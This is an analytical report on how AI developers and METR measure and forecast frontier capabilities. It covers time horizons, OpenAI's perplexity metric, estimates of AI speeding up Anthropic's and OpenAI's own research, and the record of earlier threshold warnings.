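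*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a projection that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Within two months METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecast was much too low. Her calculations were correct, but she had relied mostly on the long-run trend and adjusted only slightly for the possibility that it had changed.

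Extending a fitted line can also overestimate future growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. A developer can multiply its spending on a method quickly while that spending is small, but once the method takes a large share of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. A fitted line would miss this slowdown because it is based only on how fast the horizon grew in the past, without accounting for the causes.

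### When the tests run out

A horizon estimate is reliable only if the test set includes tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit, and the 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

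The upper end of that interval is more than twelve times the lower end, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. That is nearly 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, or more than two years at one every seven months. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the 16 hours in the table above is more a convenient starting point than a measurement.

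The logistic model shows how much information a test loses as AI models improve. The information a single question adds to an estimate of ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.02 when p is 98%, so a tester needs roughly thirteen questions at 98% to learn as much as from one at even odds. The ECI has the same weakness unless Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks.

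One remedy is to require a higher success rate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and points out that the existing tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. He is right that a higher success rate is better evidence of whether people could rely on the model. For hacking, though, reliability often matters less, because an attacker can discard the exploits that fail. A 95% horizon is also harder to measure, since it depends on a small number of failures, some of which may come from faulty tasks.

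METR's remedy is to find harder tasks, which takes a lot of human labor. If two people each had to complete 50 tasks of 160 hours, they would need 16,000 hours in total, or about eight working years. Cotra notes that METR already relies more often on estimated times for its long tasks. If those estimates were twice the true times, the horizon could also be twice as long as it should be, an error equal to four months of progress at the recent pace. Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR (2026) introduced the larger suite behind its current estimates in January, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the older ones were no longer available. The new values mostly fell within the old intervals, so the trend held, although it was now based on fewer models.

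On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at work requiring judgement than at coding.

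In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These tasks are harder to measure for a different reason than the long ones. A program can check whether code runs, but an expert has to judge whether an evaluation is useful, and experts are slow and disagree. It is also unclear where these tasks belong on a scale of hours, because a philosophical argument that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. Yet they cover some of the skills that matter most to a rating. Poor strategic judgement was one of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and a developer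 that projected only the coding trend would learn little about when that weakness might disappear.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Two days after METR's update, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to compare models without testing them on tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. He argues that later stages mainly bring out abilities the model already has. He concludes that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

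Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower score means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI calculated its published scores using code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training.

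| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

The middle column converts the published scores, assuming natural logarithms and a geometric average of the probabilities. The changes in prediction look small next to the changes in ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's curve steepened sharply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

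Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, set using perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. His example of such progress is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Perplexity doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and a developer can calculate it before teaching the model to use tools or hold a conversation, when most dangerous-capability tests would not yet be informative. Cotra welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. As of late November, though, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) had found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

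The most damaging objection comes from OpenAI's own history. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports publishing the figures, observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet those two models are 27 points apart on Epoch's index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nearly all of that progress came after pretraining, from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of it. A developer that reached an agreed limit today could keep improving its models by other means, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements included.

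Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that comparing companies is also difficult, because developers use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. Choosing a fair passage is harder, since a company's code resembles its own training data more than a rival's. Even comparisons between OpenAI's own models may be distorted. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the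 sample of text was small.

### From a trend to a threshold

These projections all assume that the trend will hold and that the tests can still distinguish between strong models. A developer that uses one in a safety report must also assume that higher scores bring the harm in question closer, and this assumption has the least evidence behind it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR's original tasks were automatically scorable, involved no other agents and seldom punished mistakes, unlike real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims that extrapolations from such scores greatly overstate what AI can do on companies' own research. An attacker inside a defended network faces opponents and can ruin the operation with one mistake, so good scores on tasks like METR's may also overstate the danger of such attacks.

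Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the easiest to connect to a trend because it is about pace. If the threshold is two years of progress in one, a slope ratio of 2 seems to be the matching cutoff. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. The estimated ratio of 1.9 is close to 2, but its interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, extends well below and above 2.

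But a ratio of 2 can arise without AI doing any of the research. The ratio of Epoch's two rates is 2.3 for the whole industry from September 2024, when the speed-up came from a new kind of model that people had invented. The ratio also depends on the baseline, as the break-date calculation showed, so Anthropic would have to name the earlier period in advance for the result to be conclusive. And the index covers tasks that are easy to check, while the threshold concerns progress in general. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about what caused the speed-up and about progress on tasks the index leaves out.

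OpenAI's perplexity figures are a weaker guide. Pachocki expects major new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. OpenAI matched four or five past cases to scores only afterwards, so they can't show that the next ability will be dangerous or that it will appear in that range. They are still a reason to test more often as a model approaches it.

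General indices also give similar scores to some models that developers rate differently, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's index, so a projection of that index could not have placed the threshold for AI self-improvement between them.

A better approach is to use Epoch's formula to project the score on a test that represents the threshold. On a hypothetical cyber benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 162.5, about the level of Fable 5, would score 38%. If the best model's level rose by 14 points over the next year, it would score 91%, while a rise of 6 points would bring it only to 67%. Experts would still have to decide what score indicates that the threshold is near, but they could do so before the model exists, and anyone could later compare the prediction with the result.

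A developer can also act on a projection without knowing exactly when models will reach a dangerous capability level. Suppose it decided, using measurements from early 2026, that a 160-hour horizon was dangerous. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the top of METR's interval and doubled every four months, models would reach 160 hours in about five months. If it was at the bottom and doubled every seven months, they would take almost three years. The central estimate, with the faster doubling, gives about 15 months. If the developer's safeguards take six months to build, it should start now, because models could reach 160 hours in about five months.

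## How do reports measure whether AI is speeding up AI research?

Developers rate AI research as one risk area among several, but if AI speeds up that research, models could reach the danger thresholds in all the other areas sooner. Suppose a developer expects its models to become dangerous in biology after gaining another 21 points on the Epoch index. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the developer has 18 months to prepare. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the developer has only nine months, and the same is true for a cyber threshold 21 points away.

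Faster research could also compound, because each better model can help build the next. How soon that might happen depends on how much models help now, and published estimates range from about 1.4 times to 12 times. Much of that range exists because the estimates measure different things.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

An "AI speed-up" may mean that one worker does a task faster, that AI does a larger share of the work, that a company's models are improving faster, or that they are improving faster because of AI.

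In a hypothetical ten-week research project, a researcher spends four weeks writing code, four waiting for experiments to run, and two deciding what to try and what the results mean. If a new model makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so the researcher finishes projects only 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67 times, because the other six weeks of work would remain.

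If the company also buys enough chips to halve the waiting time, the project takes 4.4 weeks, and the company finishes projects 2.27 times as fast as it did originally.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| One worker's speed-up | 10 times, for coding |
| Share of the work done by AI | 67% (four of the six weeks that people used to work) |
| The company's rate of progress | 2.27 times the old rate |
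| AI's part in the increase | 44% or 80%, depending on the comparison |

The last row has two answers because the speed-ups multiply. The new chips alone would have brought the rate to 1.25, so the AI seems to account for 80% of the increase. But the AI alone would have brought it to 1.56, which is only 44% of the increase. Both calculations are valid, so a company that publishes such a percentage needs to explain which comparison it made.

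The example leaves out how people change their work when part of it becomes faster. Researchers might choose projects that need a lot of code and little waiting, and speed up by more than 1.56 times. They might also run many extra experiments that teach them little, which would raise AI's share of the work but hardly change progress. For this reason, one contributor to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, called AI's share of the work a relatively useless measure.

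Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the distinction to a real claim. Its low-confidence guess for "serial labor acceleration", roughly how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to get the same amount done, is about 1.55. For research engineering alone, the guess is 1.75. Both are far below the fourfold gain in the title, and the company's overall progress would speed up even less because it also depends on computing power.

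People's own estimates of how much AI helps them may also be too high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how much people think AI helps them and how much it does. It also saw tentative signs in some respondents' public work that the highest estimates were too high.

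### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has changed its main measure several times in 2026. In its February risk report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence.

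By August, Anthropic had acknowledged in its next public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic showed to METR, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

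"Less than 2" accurately described 1.97, but it would have described 1.1 just as accurately, and a reader deciding how worried to be would want to know which figure it was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In September, Anthropic published an automation index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so their misjudgements about research could affect the figure.

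This index belongs in the second row of the table above. It is good evidence that people are handing whole pieces of work to Claude, which a coding benchmark can't show. It doesn't measure how much faster the company is moving, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the parts that limit progress. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, but researchers probably delegated the easier parts first.

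In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, but Mowshowitz reads the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In the later card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.7 on its own version of the Epoch index.

The figures 1.5 and 1.7 come from different measures, so together they don't show a rising trend. A ratio of index slopes measures the company's rate of progress, whatever the cause, while the finding in the Opus 5.5 card also depends on how much of the change came from AI. A company could correctly report 2 on one measure and 1.5 on the other in the same week.

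In the first version of its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic also warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner found that a week later the company had added that this had happened before.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

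METR held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It could also read internal surveys and documents on research Claude had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some subjects out of the interviews. METR still got far more access than outside evaluators usually do, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, gave the company credit for allowing the investigation.

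The public part of METR's case rests mainly on the ratio of Anthropic's new rate of progress to its old one, estimated at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in the year from October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the three unreleased models in METR's data finished training between July and October.

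METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez reports that almost all were close to 2. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the interval around 1.9 because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one method.

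Toby Ord interpreted the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually produces a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's. It suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests.

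A company that is catching up may improve quickly for a while without any help from AI, because it can copy methods others have already proved. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

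### How much of it came from AI

METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this number largely by ruling out other causes. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025, but it doubts they could have sustained it for a year. The timing also supports AI as a cause, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself.

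Ruling out causes works only if the list of causes is complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. People had invented those models. But an observer who knew only that computing power and staff numbers had grown steadily might have credited AI for the faster progress. METR had much better information, since it could ask the researchers what they had done.

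The researchers' accounts to METR support a large effect, though they said that AI mainly assisted them. METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. One researcher said his colleagues had found promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. In the ten-week project example, this would shorten the two weeks of deciding as well as the four weeks of coding.

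Staff polls gave higher figures. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered casually on Slack and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. The ten-week project shows how both kinds of figure could be right. If AI made the six weeks of human work 12 times as fast but didn't shorten the four weeks of waiting, the whole project would go 2.2 times as fast.

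METR warned that the index covers only easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Both warnings suggest that the true acceleration is smaller than the index shows. But a benchmark can also miss real progress. METR noted that improvement on mathematics tests had not sped up much, even while models were solving famous open problems.

METR also looked for obstacles that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms. It found no major ones for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view several times as it received more information. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said the report had shifted his expectations a lot towards earlier superintelligence.

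### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

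The missing material included METR's analysis of possible obstacles to further progress and forecasts for future models. Some of it was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publication would still have left some questions open, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

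Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, adding to the risks that worried METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

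His argument is strongest for descriptions of research methods and weaker for forecasts of future scores, since a rival who knows how good a model will be learns little about how to build it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and he suggested that Congress obtain the full version. The redactions leave outsiders almost nothing with which to test METR's 80%, though outsiders can test its ratio of 1.9 against public scores, as Tadepalli did.

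### Does a ratio near 2 cross Anthropic's threshold?

A ratio of 1.9 looks as though it should nearly settle whether Anthropic has met its AI research threshold. The policy asks for more than a ratio, however. Zinner sets out its conditions, and there are two routes. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. The other route is the doubling of pace, and it has several parts:

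- Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate.
- The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

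METR's figures are harder to apply because the size of the speedup depends on whether progress is compared with the old rate or with the rate there would have been without AI. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, because hiring and other causes would have raised it anyway. Progress is then only 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. With the same 80% share, Anthropic's progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which is close to the top of METR's interval.

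This calculation is rough and uses one of the two readings of the 80% that the table of quantities allows, but it shows why informed people can accept METR's numbers and disagree about the threshold. Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written by her colleagues, found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, an earlier date than the one she considered. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low in either case.

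In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on expected progress. This avoids much of the argument about the past, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Deciding early is still safer, because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already done. But a company that relies on a forecast could publish at least its central estimate and range, so that others can later check whether it was right.

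### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do each day than about its overall pace. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight hours that people worked. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that more computing power had become available at the same time.

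These figures mostly measure effort, including the hours agents spend on approaches that fail. OpenAI acknowledged that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

The November report is more useful because it includes estimated success rates. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work.

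| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

This unevenness, which OpenAI calls "jagged", matters for the overall pace because the slowest necessary step limits a project, as the waiting time did in the ten-week example. Agents that reliably watch a training run save a researcher some tedious hours, but they don't help much if she spends most of her week building test environments.

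The variation also makes the rise from 23% to 46% difficult to interpret. Suppose monitoring made up 20% of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and code for running models made up the rest. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If monitoring then grew to 60% of the tasks, success would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The rise could also understate the improvement, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool.

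Use of the agents grew faster than their success. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth about $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, while the heaviest tenth of users reached $23,000 or more. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, so these figures are best read as a measure of how much researchers used the agents. By October, each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

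OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Accepting the first trade implies that 60 people with agents can do at least as much as 100 without them. If output rises in proportion to headcount, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. Both choices are hypothetical, but staff had to weigh the agents against something else they need. The results are far below the twelvefold gains in Anthropic's Slack polls.

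In another poll, with a question close to OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This supports the High rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, although the sample is small and the researchers knew which model they were evaluating.

In interviews about where ideas came from, researchers gave AI a smaller role. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited only people for both models. Staff also complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced careless work that people had to check closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims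 AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that some assignments looked complete but contained mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. A success rate that doesn't account for this effort will overstate the time agents save.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends are a poor guide to how well AI can do a company's own research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, even though general scores had kept rising. If he is right, a developer could report rapid progress on an index while its models had barely improved at the work that produces new models.

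OpenAI's November figures support half of this argument, because they suggest that real research is much harder for AI than the benchmark tasks are. Applying METR's time-horizon method roughly to the two pairs of success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February, was 12 hours on METR's own tasks, about five times the October figure. The comparison is loose because the models and the tasks both differ.

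The same calculation is evidence against the claim that results are flat. A rise from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months means a doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates for benchmark tasks. On these numbers, AI's ability at real research is well behind its benchmark results but is growing at a similar speed. The March figure is less certain because it is shorter than any task in the comparison. Part of the growth may also come from the change in what researchers delegate.

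Another reply is that AI can speed up research without finishing tasks alone. Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of their gains came from assistance, which is compatible with a low rate of unaided success. An agent that gets most of the way through a six-hour task and then needs half an hour of help fails by OpenAI's measure, but it may have saved its user most of a day. Naam's evidence is therefore better for judging when AI could do research by itself than whether it is already making people faster.

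OpenAI could settle much of the dispute about the trend by keeping a fixed sample of its March tasks and giving it to each new model. Changes in which tasks researchers choose could then not affect the result, and OpenAI could publish the scores while keeping the tasks private. To measure the time saved, it could randomly assign some projects to teams with an older model and compare how long they take. This would put the company at some disadvantage in a race, and its staff's median answer of 40% of headcount suggests how much.

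## Have developers' warnings about their next models come true?

Between February and December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about three capability thresholds that their coming models might reach. In each case, the company applied the stricter safeguards within five months of its first warning, but as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. This is better evidence that the companies prepared in time than that they can predict what their models will do.

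### OpenAI's promise to forecast

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, because some protections, such as tighter security, take time to build. Its Preparedness team was to study how dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger, write an "early warning" when needed, and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

A forecast could also trigger the framework's rules on security, release and development before any model had reached the level in question.

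The framework did not require OpenAI to publish any of these forecasts, or to attach dates or probabilities to them. OpenAI's public warnings about biology and cybersecurity in 2025 included neither dates nor probabilities. The monthly reports may have contained both, but the framework provided for sharing those reports only with the board and within the company.

### Anthropic's warning about the next Claude

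In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well short of the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which added stronger protection against theft of the model and against its misuse for weapons. But the model had given some help to volunteers attempting harmless tasks that stood in for weapons work. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

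Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model was clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, and reserved the right to remove them if they proved unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a second new model, was far below the threshold, so the warning was wrong about one of the two models that could count as "next".

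Soon after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also decided to apply safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. The safeguards' arrival therefore could not show that the warning had been right. The warning was still useful, because it gave Anthropic time to build classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous exchanges, and to pay outsiders to attack them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Opus 4 came out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later reported that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that the company had been improving the safeguards ever since.

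### OpenAI's warnings about biology

OpenAI gave its first biology warning on 25 February 2025, with deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and predicts that models will cross the High threshold "in the near future". On 16 April, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) repeated the warning almost word for word while rating both models below High. The warning became more definite on 18 June, when *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company expected that upcoming models "will reach" High.

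On 17 July it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and other tools. The first warning had come 142 days earlier and the firmest 29 days earlier.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed evidence for the rating. On ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. On another laboratory test, it scored higher than OpenAI's other models but still below the median expert. In April, one version of o3 had scored 43% on that test, slightly above the expert median of 42%, but its score fell after OpenAI did more to remove answers that the model could find online. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological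 harm.

Instead, OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been just short of the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model past it. This is a sensible way to avoid missing gradual progress. But the July rating then rested partly on the same judgement as the February warning, so it was not an independent check on that warning.

### OpenAI's warnings about cybersecurity

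OpenAI used almost the same words about hacking in November 2025, when its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rated that model below High and predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". On 10 December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) added that the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. It cited a rise in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) covered the warning the same day. OpenAI had not said when the first High model would arrive.

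The scores could not have been used to predict when a model would reach High. If the improvement had continued at the same rate on the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, the best model would have scored about 96% three months later, leaving the test almost nothing to measure. But a model could solve nearly every practice exercise and still be some way from High, which OpenAI defined as being able to write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

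OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2026), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that on 5 February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The classification was again a precaution, and it came two to three months after the November warning and 57 days after the December post.

### Misses and surprises

The table sets out these cases and adds GPT-6 Astra. Lead time runs from the public statement to the rating or safeguards.

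| Threshold | Statement | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | February 2025: "substantial probability" for the next model | May 2025: applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution; Sonnet 4 stayed below | 3 months |
| OpenAI, High in biology | 25 February 2025: "in the near future" | 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent, as a precaution | 142 days |
| The same | 18 June 2025: upcoming models "will reach" it | The same | 29 days |
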